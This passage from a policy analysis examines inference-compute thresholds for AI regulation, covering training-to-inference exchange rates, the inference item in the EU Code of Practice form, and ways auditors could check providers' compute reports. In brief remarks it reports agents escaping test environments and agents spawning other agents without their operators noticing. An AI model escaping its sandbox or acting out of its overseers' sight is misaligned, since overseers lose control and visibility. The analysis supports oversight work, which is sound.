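If the baseline is one token and the measured quantity is a whole request, an ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens exceeds the baseline by three orders of magnitude. At the proposal's conversion rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as one trained with 10^26 FLOP whenever it wrote a page or two of text. A model trained with slightly more than 10^23 FLOP would exceed the EU threshold in the same way. The rule would then cover hundreds of models because of ordinary chatbot use.

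The example also describes the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. Elsewhere the paper correctly describes the step from 10^11 to 10^14 as three. The reference point may have changed, since a compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses about 10^12 FLOP per token, and 10^15 is three orders of magnitude above that. The larger model's inference compute would be a natural starting point because the 2023 rates compare two systems with equal performance, but the proposal measures the excess from the smaller model's own baseline.

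Changing the baseline to a typical request would remove the worst of the problem, but someone would have to decide what is typical and for which model. Suppose a short request consists of a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer. The table applies four possible baselines to the worked case. It credits three orders of magnitude of inference compute as two orders of magnitude of training compute, and gives no credit beyond that.

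| Baseline | FLOP | Worked case relative to baseline | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, compute-optimal model | 4.1 × 10^11 | 730 times | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| One token, gpt-oss-120b | 1.03 × 10^10 | 29,000 times | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Short request, compute-optimal model | 8.1 × 10^14 | 0.4 times | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Short request, gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 × 10^13 | 14 times | 2.9 × 10^25 |

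The results differ by a factor of 100, even though the model, the question and the reasoning are the same in every row. None of the 20,000 reasoning tokens count as excess when the baseline is a short request to the compute-optimal model. A compute-optimal model with the same training compute as gpt-oss-120b would have about 203 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion per token. Ignoring attention compute, gpt-oss-120b can therefore write about 40 times as many tokens for the same compute.

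Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that compute-optimality is "somewhat artificial" and that most models depart from it. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of models' actual size to their compute-optimal size falls by 42% a year. A baseline calculated from training compute would therefore overstate a typical new model's normal inference compute by more each year.

Developers have a good reason to make models smaller than the traditional optimum, because smaller models are cheaper to sample from repeatedly. Roberts and colleagues extend the usual scaling law to include k, the number of attempts per question:

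expected loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The last term falls as the number of attempts rises. The researchers then look for the best model within two budgets, 6ND for training and 2Nk for inference. With an inference budget of 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a 70-billion-parameter model can make one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten. By this calculation, the best models are far smaller than compute-optimal ones and are trained on far more data.

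They fitted the law to 106 models and trained further small models to check its predictions, which held up. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for large training budgets are extrapolations. Still, the result suggests that no single amount of inference naturally goes with a given amount of training, because the best size for a model depends on how its developer expects people to use it.

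### Tokens against training compute in 2026

Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate more recently, in August 2026. He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His four main tests were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

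He sorted the results into bands by training compute and number of tokens. He averaged the ten best scores for each combination and drew a curve through the averages for each level of training compute. The curves show how many tokens models with different amounts of training needed to reach the same score.

On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. These totals apparently cover all 198 questions in the test, so one pass would average about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question, respectively.

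The ratio between the two totals is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives 1.4 orders of magnitude in the text, which would be a ratio of 25. Both figures fall within the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated. He presents his result as agreeing with theirs, although he counted tokens and they measured inference in FLOP.

Converting his token counts into FLOP requires knowing the models' sizes. In compute-optimal training, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute is about 3.2 times smaller. Each of its tokens takes about 3.2 times fewer FLOP, so the ratio of 14.4 in tokens becomes about 4.5 in FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Inference would then be a much better substitute for training than the 2023 estimates suggested.

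However, few of these models are likely to be compute-optimal. The larger gpt-oss model used nine times as much training compute as the smaller one but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. If the models in his comparison had a similarly small difference in size, the FLOP ratio would be about 10. He acknowledges that token counts are less precise when models use different amounts of compute per token.

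The bands add more uncertainty because each is half an order of magnitude wide. Models in two bands one order apart could differ in training compute by a factor of about 3 to 32. Many of the training figures are estimates, because the companies don't publish them. Each curve also joins the best models at each token level instead of following one model as it writes more. If better-designed models also tend to write longer chains, part of the improvement along the curve comes from their design, not from the extra tokens.

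His clearest finding is that the gains level off, as they did in every half-year period he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token level. He sees this as evidence that training thresholds still work. But on most of the tests, the number of tokens at which the best score occurred rose over time, so a limit based on measurements of last year's models may be too low for this year's.

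### One pair of models, several rates

The two gpt-oss models show how much the rate depends on the task. OpenAI released them together, and both have adjustable reasoning effort, so Ruiloba Portilla could compare how each gained from extra training and from extra tokens. An exchange rate follows from such a comparison:

x = (points gained per tenfold increase in training) / (points gained per tenfold increase in inference)

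On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. Using the smaller model's gain in the formula would give an exchange rate about five times as high as using the larger model's. On tau2-bench, which tests how well agents handle customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

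The larger model's advantage was generally biggest on the harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model already does fairly well on easy problems and cannot make good use of more reasoning on hard ones. Each slope is based on only two effort settings, so the exact ratios mean little. But even a rough difference of this size is a serious problem for a law with a single rate, and a law with several rates would have to specify which kind of task each request belongs to.

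There isn't enough data to say whether the rate is changing over time. Ruiloba Portilla calls his estimate a snapshot, because tracking the rate would take repeated measurements at the same levels of training compute. His tests also lean towards science and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and extra inference tends to help most.

### From 10^24 to 10^27

Ord's hypothetical model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches a 10^27 FLOP model by using 10,000 times the inference. Four orders of magnitude of inference therefore replace three of training, so x, the number of orders of inference needed to replace one of training, is 1.33. This rate is reasonable, since it lies between one and two and is only slightly less favourable to inference than the 1.16 from the GPQA token counts. It is also consistent with an estimate Ord cites, that ten times the inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times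 the training. At that rate, 10,000 times the inference would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the training, a range that includes the 1,000 in his example.

It is much less certain that the rate would hold over such a wide range. Villalobos and Atkinson expected training compute savings of more than three orders of magnitude only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they estimated that this would take five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute. For other tasks, they thought combinations of techniques might save two to three orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus he found slightly weaken Ord's worry.

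We can't settle the matter from his data, though, because it doesn't cover repeated sampling. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much is 10 million tokens, about 76 times gpt-oss-120b's maximum context length. A system could use that many only by splitting the work into many chains and selecting or combining the results.

To show that large increases are possible, Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference. The ARC-AGI-1 test of o3 holds the model constant, and using about 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 12 points. That is a large gain, but not obviously as large as the gain from several orders of magnitude more training compute.

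A regulator thus can't rule out a case like this for some easily checked tasks. But the example would be a poor basis for a general conversion rule, because the rule would apply the same multiplier to tasks where the gains had stopped much earlier.

### GPT-4o and o1

Many models can use long reasoning only because their developers trained them to do so. An article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the reasoning model o1 at its high effort setting. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions.

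o1 had extra reinforcement learning that taught it to reason, and it wrote much longer chains than GPT-4o before answering. The article estimates that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's main training run. It argues that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it to continue that run. It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

A regulator who credited the whole gain to inference would overstate the exchange rate. To separate the effects of training and inference, an evaluator would need to test both models with both short and long reasoning. The comparison covers only GPT-4o with short reasoning and o1 with long reasoning. GPT-4o might have improved a little if asked for longer answers, and o1 might have beaten GPT-4o even with short chains. Most of the gain may well come from combining o1's training with long reasoning,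 in which case there is no correct way to divide it between training and inference.

Testing a model at several effort settings doesn't solve this problem. The weights of gpt-oss-120b stay the same when it performs better at high effort, but it has already had the training that makes long reasoning useful. The conversion rate measured this way applies to models with similar training and could greatly overstate the value of inference compute for a model without it.

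This also risks counting some compute twice. According to Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning models performed as well on some tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. The legal total for a model like o1 already includes its reinforcement learning, perhaps a tenth of the original training compute. If a law then multiplied that total by ten to account for longer reasoning, the result would be about 11 times the original compute instead of 10. The error is small here, but it grows with the share of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's article reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed the compute for pre-training. If the two were equal, the same calculation would give 20 times the original compute instead of 10.

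DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Its reasoning chains became useful during those steps, so a conversion rate measured before them would have been very different from one measured after.

The legal total counts a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, although their effects evidently differ. Ord mentions a lower training threshold for models prepared for heavy inference, which would at least avoid having to split the gain.

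### Whose inference, and when

Even with a reliable exchange rate, a combined threshold would need a figure for inference compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives four reasons why inference compute is an insufficient basis for regulating advanced agents:

- Researchers have studied scaling laws for only a few inference methods.
- Several parties can run parts of the inference in parallel.
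- It is unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store its results and another agent can use them later, perhaps without knowing where they came from.
- Some agents keep learning while in use, which blurs the line between inference and training.

Some of these difficulties are manageable if the count covers a completed task in a test, or a loop that the provider runs itself. But converting inference compute into training compute also requires a single figure for the whole model, and inference compute varies between requests. Under the proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos, the same model could be above the threshold when it works on a proof and below it when it translates a sentence. The developer of an open model might never learn that a user had run it with enough inference compute to exceed the threshold.

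The most workable approach is to fix a budget, such as the largest amount of inference that a determined user could put to good use, and calculate the equivalent training compute from that. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, warns that including deployment inference in a threshold "would face serious problems". The main problem with a fixed budget is that the conversion loses its purpose. A regulator can calculate training compute before a model exists, but can calculate the training equivalent of its inference only after someone has measured how well the finished model uses extra reasoning, with the full budget and on relevant tasks. The regulator can then use those test results directly. Converting them into a hypothetical amount of training introduces errors from the exchange rate and adds no new information about what the model can do.

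## Reporting the figure and checking it

The EU has an official form with a field for inference compute. Very few people will see what a provider enters, and two honest providers of the same model could enter figures that differ by a factor of several hundred. Checking a figure is even harder, because most available methods detect overstated counts better than understated ones.

### The inference item in the EU form

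The form is part of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the form for download and lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has made no commitment about the form.

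The form is an appendix to the transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories must document everything the form covers when they place a model on the EU market, though they may use a different layout. One item is the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", given in floating-point operations to at least two significant figures. In a second field, the provider describes the computational task and the hardware behind the figure.

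This item is in the energy part of the form, next to the megawatt-hours used for training. A separate part covers computational resources, but only those used during training. Oliver and Bommasani explain the item's placement in a footnote. Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists the technical documentation that providers must keep, includes the "energy consumption of the model", which they take to cover both training and inference. Energy use during inference also depends on things other than the model, such as the chips, so they ask only for the amount of computation, which depends on the model alone.

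So the item wasn't designed to measure capability, and no legal duty depends on how large the figure is. The figure is the compute for one benchmark task that the provider chooses, which differs from the usual quantities (compute per token, compute per request or a provider's total).

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, may see the figure, and so may the national authorities that supervise AI systems. The AI Office first has to request it, either on its own initiative or because a national authority has asked it to. According to Oliver and Bommasani, the request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's work at the time. The recipients must keep the information confidential. The form gives companies that build products on the model no right to the figure, and the code only encourages signatories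 to consider publishing some of their documentation.

OpenAI probably doesn't have to document the item for gpt-oss-120b. The transparency measures exempt models released under free and open-source licences that meet certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. OpenAI released the weights under an open licence, and Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

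### What the sample values imply

The form's sample values for this item are 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP for the amount, "generating 100000 tokens" for the task and 64 Nvidia A100 chips for the hardware. If all three described one measurement, each token would take 5.1 × 10^12 FLOP. The 2N rule would then imply a model with about 2.5 trillion active parameters, roughly 500 times as many as gpt-oss-120b has.

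The sample values are in separate fields and probably only show the expected format. Other samples in the form don't fit them either. The sample model size is 7.3 × 10^10 total parameters, and a model of that size would need only about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens, even if it used all its parameters for every token.

The larger problem is that "generating 100,000 tokens" doesn't define a specific task. The table gives the compute for gpt-oss-120b, including attention, under five readings of the phrase.

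| What "generating 100,000 tokens" might mean | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100 texts of 1,000 tokens, with almost no prompt | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| 100 answers of 1,000 tokens, each to a 1,000-token question | 2.1 × 10^15 |
| One continuous text of 100,000 tokens | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| 100 answers of 1,000 tokens, each after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, as in the worked case | 3.0 × 10^16 |
| The same 100 answers, each chosen by vote from 16 chains | 4.6 × 10^17 |

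The highest figure is about 440 times the lowest, although the model is the same and the user receives 100,000 tokens in every case. The highest figure is also close to the form's sample value. An official who received a figure of that size could not tell whether it came from a model with trillions of active parameters or a much smaller one that writes a lot of hidden text.

The first three readings differ because the form doesn't specify the length of the prompt or of each text. The last two also depend on whether reasoning tokens count as generated tokens and how many samples the system draws. A careful provider would explain all this in the second field, but the form doesn't require it and the sample description omits it.

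The form also leaves open how to account for numerical precision. It refers to floating-point operations, so a provider that serves its model in 8-bit integers might leave out most of the arithmetic. Batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, matters only for estimates based on chip time. Such an estimate would also require the duration of the run and the utilisation of the chips, but the sample entry gives only their number and type, so the AI Office couldn't recalculate the figure from it.

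Two significant figures imply too much precision when so much of the method is left open. The Commission could fix this without changing the Act, because the form lets providers choose the method only until the Commission sets one in a delegated act (a more detailed rule that the AI Act empowers it to adopt). It could prescribe a standard task, such as one answer to a 1,000-token question with 20,000 tokens of reasoning, and require providers to include attention and count all number formats equally. The entry for gpt-oss-120b would then be 3.0 × 10^14. A second entry at the model's highest reasoning setting would be more useful to a safety regulator, though it would go beyond the item's stated purpose.

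### A request to delete the item

The form first appeared in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). A five-page industry response, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked for the inference item to be removed. The response doesn't name its author, but the German parliament's lobby register attributes it to Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economics ministry in Berlin on 8 April 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

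Microsoft's main argument was that the item goes beyond the AI Act, which in its view concerns only the compute used to develop a model. It also listed the item among requirements that touch on trade secrets "without clear value for regulatory outcomes".

Annex XI gives the legal argument some support, because the relevant part is described as covering the model's elements and its development process. But that part lists the computational resources used to train the model and the model's energy consumption as separate points, and only the first is limited to training. A model also uses energy when it runs, so the footnote's reading is at least as natural as Microsoft's. The final code kept the item.

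The argument about trade secrets has some merit, because an official who knows the task can use the figure to estimate how many active parameters the model has, which many companies keep secret. For example, 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP for 100 texts of 1,000 tokens each is 10^10 FLOP per token. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the model has about 5 billion active parameters.

This reveals little that the AI Office couldn't already work out. The Office can also request the training compute and the number of training tokens, each to two significant figures. Dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives a rough number of active parameters, provided that the model trained on each token once and reinforcement learning used little compute. With the form's sample values of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the result is about 270 billion.

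The form gives national authorities only a range for the model's size, one significant figure for the amount of data and an order of magnitude for the training compute. Yet they may see the inference figure to two significant figures, which partly undoes the care taken with the other items. The confidentiality rules still apply, but giving national authorities only an order of magnitude for inference too would be more consistent.

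Microsoft is also partly right about the item's regulatory value. As it stands, the item can't be used to compare models, because each provider chooses its own task. Standardising the task would solve this better than deleting the item. An official could then estimate a model's energy use by multiplying the standard figure by the number of requests and adjusting for the hardware. Microsoft has since signed the code, so it has committed to documenting the item it wanted removed.

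### The Commission's requests since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

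No public account of the requests mentions training or inference compute. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), a Commission spokesman said that the requests went to more than 30 companies and were mainly about safety and security and about copyright. Mondaq adds that the safety questions covered independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

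The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

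These are summaries of the requests, so they may have left out a question about compute. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have drafted their documentation by now. For signatories, that includes the inference item, so the AI Office could ask for it at short notice. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for inaccurate, incomplete or misleading responses is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

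A fine deters false reporting only if someone can detect it. Under the code, signatories control the quality of their own documentation, and nobody else has to confirm the inference figure. Virkkunen also told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If an agent starts other agents without its operator noticing, even an honest provider may fail to count the compute those agents use.

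### Logs and invoices

The easiest records to check are the ones a provider already keeps for billing. A company that sells access by the token records how many tokens each request used and sends the customer a copy as an invoice. An auditor can add up the token counts, multiply by the FLOP per token and compare the result with the declared figure.

Billing records are a useful check on the token count a provider reports, because the provider earns more by overstating tokens to customers but would stay below a compute threshold by understating them to a regulator. If it reported fewer tokens than it billed, it would have to explain the difference. To hide the difference, it would have to bill for fewer tokens and lose revenue, or keep a false set of records, which customers' invoices could expose.

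The token total on an invoice is still only an approximate measure of compute. A million requests like the worked case use 22 billion tokens and 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP a day. The same number of tokens in 22 million texts of 1,000 tokens each would take 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, because attention takes much less compute in short texts. The auditor therefore needs the length of each request as well as the total token count.

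Cached input can cause a larger error. When the worked case includes nine web searches, an auditor who treated all billed input as new would overstate the token count by a factor of 5.4.

The most serious gap is compute that never appears on an invoice. A provider might generate sixteen chains, return one and charge a flat price for the premium service. Fixed-fee monthly subscriptions may involve no token charges, and a company's use of its own models produces no customer invoice. In all these cases, the auditor needs the serving software's logs, which only the provider holds.

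### Auditing tokens that customers can't see

In the worked example, a customer would pay for 21,000 output tokens and see only 1,000 of them. A dishonest provider could claim that the model wrote 30,000. It could also have the model write filler, which would use real compute without improving the answer.

*CoIn* (2025) proposes a way for an independent auditor to check the hidden tokens. The provider turns each one into a numerical fingerprint and combines the fingerprints in a hash tree. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The software hashes the fingerprints, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one code remains for the whole chain. The provider gives the auditor this code and the claimed number of tokens.

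The auditor can then ask to see a few randomly chosen fingerprints. For a chain of 20,000 tokens, the tree has 15 levels, so the provider needs only about 15 other codes to prove that a given fingerprint belongs to the tree. If the provider invented the token count and doesn't have the tokens, the proof fails. A second test checks for filler by measuring whether the hidden passages are related to each other and to the answer. This test is statistical, so it can miss well-written filler and flag real reasoning that digresses.

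The error rates of statistical tests matter less if the auditor judges a provider on many requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a test flags 90% of falsified chains and 1% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 chains, it would flag about 10 if the provider were honest and about 55 if the provider had falsified 5% of them. With 55 flagged, the auditor could be confident that something was wrong, even though about 10 of those chains would be honest.

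A provider can miscount visible tokens as well as hidden ones, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "unlikely" as one token, and the provider could bill it as two, "un" and "likely". *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can overcharge in this way without raising suspicion, and proposes charging by the character instead. If the tokenizer is public, as it is for gpt-oss-120b, an auditor can split the text again and compare the counts. A difference isn't proof of fraud, because models sometimes write a word in an unusual combination of tokens.

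Both papers are about protecting customers from inflated bills. A regulator has to worry about under-reporting, which the methods do much less to prevent. A provider that wants to report only 5,000 of 20,000 reasoning tokens can build its hash tree from those 5,000, and every proof will succeed, because the tree can show that the listed tokens exist but not that the list is complete. The test for related passages might detect that three-quarters of the reasoning is missing, but a provider could avoid that by leaving out whole chains.

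### Running the computation again

An auditor who has the model can test whether it produced a recorded answer. This matters because the FLOP per token depends on the model. A provider could claim to have used gpt-oss-20b, with 3.6 billion active parameters, when it had used gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion. That would understate the FLOP from the weights by about 30%, and the error could be far larger for other pairs of models.

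Because the whole text already exists, the auditor can run it through the model in one forward pass instead of generating it again token by token. That pass calculates what the model would have predicted at each position. For the worked case, it takes the same 3.0 × 10^14 FLOP as the original request, but the idealised chip that needs 21 seconds to generate the text for a single user could check it in about half a second. At a million such requests a day, checking one in a thousand would take about seven minutes of chip time daily.

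An exact comparison usually fails even if everyone is honest. Computers round off the results of floating-point additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip, the software and the other requests in the batch. A useful check has to allow for these small differences and still detect a different model.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method meant to detect a changed model, a changed prompt or a lower numerical precision. While the model runs, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of its hidden states, which are intermediate results of the computation. The auditor recalculates these states from the recorded text and checks whether they are close enough to the fingerprint.

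*DiFR* (2025) can instead use the tokens themselves as evidence. The random numbers that serving software uses to pick tokens come from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who knows the seed can reuse the same random numbers and see which token the reference model would have picked. Rounding differences occasionally cause a mismatch, but using a different model causes them more often. A subtle change, such as slightly lower precision, causes few mismatches, so detecting it takes more tokens than detecting a different model.

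For both methods, the auditor has to choose how much disagreement to tolerate. A strict limit flags honest providers whose chips round differently, while a loose one lets through a slightly altered model. The auditor should first measure the disagreement between honest runs on several kinds of hardware, since an error rate from one set of chips may not apply to another.

The auditor needs the weights, the prompt and every generated token, including the hidden reasoning. TOPLOC also requires the stored fingerprints, and the seed-based check requires the seed and the sampling settings. Anyone can get the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but a company with a closed model would have to give them to a trusted party or let the auditor work inside its facilities. Prompts may also contain users' private data. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is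 insufficient. It could then set the benchmark task, so it wouldn't need users' private prompts.

Recomputation, like the hash tree, can't detect chains that the provider leaves out. If a provider generates sixteen chains and submits only the one it selects, that chain passes every test because the model did write it. The audited record would contain 22,000 of the 337,000 tokens generated. A seed could help if the auditor assigned it before the request. The provider could still generate sixteen chains with sixteen seeds, but only one would match the assigned seed, and returning any other would expose the selection. The seed wouldn't reveal extra chains that influence the answer less directly, for example through notes that the provider omits from the record.

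Random checks also miss rare events. If a provider misreports a share f of its requests and the auditor checks m of them with a perfect test, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 1% of requests are misreported, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only one in a million is misreported, even 10,000 checks give just a 1% chance. The requests that matter most for dangerous capabilities are likely to be that rare, so an auditor should check long, compute-heavy requests more often than ordinary ones.

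### Chip-hours and electricity

An inspector can use physical records to find work that is missing from the logs, because chips take time and electricity to do arithmetic whether or not anyone records the tokens. The inspector can start with the number of chips and the hours they ran. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Serving a million requests like the worked case each day would therefore take at least 83 chip-hours a day, and if a provider claimed to have done it with 50, its count would be wrong.

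Understatement is harder to prove because real utilisation can be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. Suppose the provider used 5,000 chip-hours that day and declared one chain per request, or 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP in total. Utilisation would then be 1.7%, which is low but possible if memory is the bottleneck. If the provider had secretly generated sixteen chains per request, the total would be 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP and utilisation would be 26%, which is also plausible. Chip-hours alone can't distinguish the two cases, even though the second uses about fifteen times as much compute.

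An inspector could narrow the range by running the declared workload on a few of the provider's chips, with the same software and batch size, and measuring how long it takes. If the test showed that 400 chip-hours were enough, the provider would need to explain the other 4,600. There might be a good explanation, since operators keep spare chips for busy hours and may also use the same chips for training or research. To rule these out, the inspector would need job records for the whole site, which also come from the provider.

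Electricity is a useful check because the power company meters it independently. If the hypothetical chip draws 700 watts, it can perform at most 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so the million requests need at least 58 kilowatt-hours. At 5% utilisation and the same power draw, they would need about 1,200 kilowatt-hours. Cooling adds to the total, and a chip waiting for memory draws less power than one at full speed, but still a substantial amount. A site's meter also measures only the combined electricity use of all the site's customers and models.

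The same range of utilisation limits what the AI Office could learn about energy from the form's inference item. The Office could learn more if providers also reported how many kilowatt-hours the benchmark task used on the hardware they name. Providers would have to run the task to measure this, and an inspector with a power meter could repeat the measurement.

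## How the accounting choice changes who crosses a threshold

A limit on inference compute needs a number and a rule for what counts towards it, and the rule can matter more. One request to gpt-oss-120b can count as anywhere from 1.0 × 10^13 to 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, depending on what the provider includes.

### Five totals for one request

Suppose a provider answers the question in the worked case with best-of-16, and a reward model the size of gpt-oss-120b reads all the chains in full. A law sets a hypothetical limit of 10^15 FLOP per request. The provider could arrive at any of these totals, which leave out attention:

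| What the provider counts | Tokens | FLOP | Over 10^15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer only | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^13 | No |
| The whole chain behind that answer | 22,000 | 2.2 × 10^14 | No |
| Generation of all 16 chains | 337,000 | 3.4 × 10^15 | Yes |
| Generation and full scoring | 689,000 | 7.0 × 10^15 | Yes |
| Generation and full scoring, on total parameters | 689,000 | 1.6 × 10^17 | Yes |

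Only the 7.0 × 10^15 figure matches the arithmetic the chips do with the weights. A provider that counts only the chain behind the chosen answer appears to use less than a quarter of the limit, but it actually uses seven times the limit.

The highest total is about 16,000 times the lowest. Counting hidden reasoning multiplies the total by 22, discarded chains by 15, the reward model by 2 and inactive experts by 23. If a law counted inactive experts, even a single chain would total 5.1 × 10^15 FLOP, which is over the limit.

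The effect of each omission depends on where the limit lies. With a limit of 5 × 10^15, the provider could get below it by leaving out only the reward model. At 10^14, one ordinary chain would exceed the limit. Including attention raises every total but doesn't push any of them across 10^15.

### Four designs of threshold

A legislator also has to decide what the limit applies to. Suppose four laws set these hypothetical limits:

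- 10^11 FLOP per token
- 10^15 FLOP per request
- 10^15 FLOP for the largest single request that a model's settings allow
- 10^23 FLOP a year for everything that one operator runs

Four hypothetical cases show which uses the laws would cover. In the first, gpt-oss-120b summarises a harmless 120,000-token document in 1,000 tokens. In the second, someone runs gpt-oss-20b on their own computer and asks it 5,000 times for a program that breaks into a particular computer system. Each attempt has a 1,000-token question and 5,000 tokens of output, and the user tests each program on a copy of the system. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one works is over 99%.

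The third case is an old chatbot with 70 billion parameters, all active, and a maximum context of 2,048 tokens. Each day it answers a thousand requests of 2,000 tokens each. The fourth is a translation app whose model has a billion parameters and accepts at most 4,000 tokens. It handles 100 million requests a day, also of 2,000 tokens each.

| Case | Per token | Per request | Largest request allowed | Per year |
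|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summary | 1.0 × 10^10 | **1.2 × 10^15** | **1.3 × 10^15** | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| 5,000 break-in attempts | 7.2 × 10^9 | 4.3 × 10^13 | 9.4 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^17 |
| Old chatbot | **1.4 × 10^11** | 2.8 × 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Translation app | 2.0 × 10^9 | 4.0 × 10^12 | 8.0 × 10^12 | **1.5 × 10^23** |

Bold figures are over the limit, and all of them leave out attention. Every design catches something harmless, and none catches the break-in attempts.

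Lower limits wouldn't help much. A per-request limit would have to be below 4.3 × 10^13 to catch the attacker's individual requests, and it would then also catch every request to gpt-oss-120b of more than about 4,200 tokens. A yearly limit low enough to catch the attacker would also catch anyone who sent gpt-oss-120b a thousand questions a year like the one in the worked case.

A per-token limit is easy to calculate in advance, but it mostly measures a model's active size. It would cover the old chatbot but not gpt-oss-120b, however long gpt-oss-120b reasoned. Developers could stay below the limit by splitting their models into more experts, using fewer of them per token and having the model generate more tokens. This would encourage the long reasoning that first made legislators worry about inference.

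If the limit applied to each request, a provider could stay under it by capping gpt-oss-120b at about 98,000 tokens and having software send the rest as a new request. It could also leave best-of-16 to its customers, whose 16 separate requests would each be under the limit. A user who wanted a summary of a long document would have to split the document in two, which would make the summary worse without improving safety.

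A limit on the largest request allowed gives each model one figure, which the provider knows before release. If attention is counted, gpt-oss-20b would exceed the limit, so this design comes closest to catching the break-in attempts. But the model would exceed it because of its long context, which many harmless models share. A provider could respond by lowering the maximum per call and letting another company sell the more intensive service.

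If the largest configuration includes repeated attempts, it has no upper bound unless the provider limits how often a customer can send the same question, and nobody can set such a limit for an open model.

A yearly total measures how much a service is used. A service that handles a million requests like the worked case every day uses about 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP a year, which is still under the limit, while the translation app exceeds it. A company could stay under the limit by dividing its traffic among subsidiaries or hosts. It could also switch to smaller models, which would save energy but would be little evidence that its service is less dangerous.

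### A lower training threshold for reasoning models

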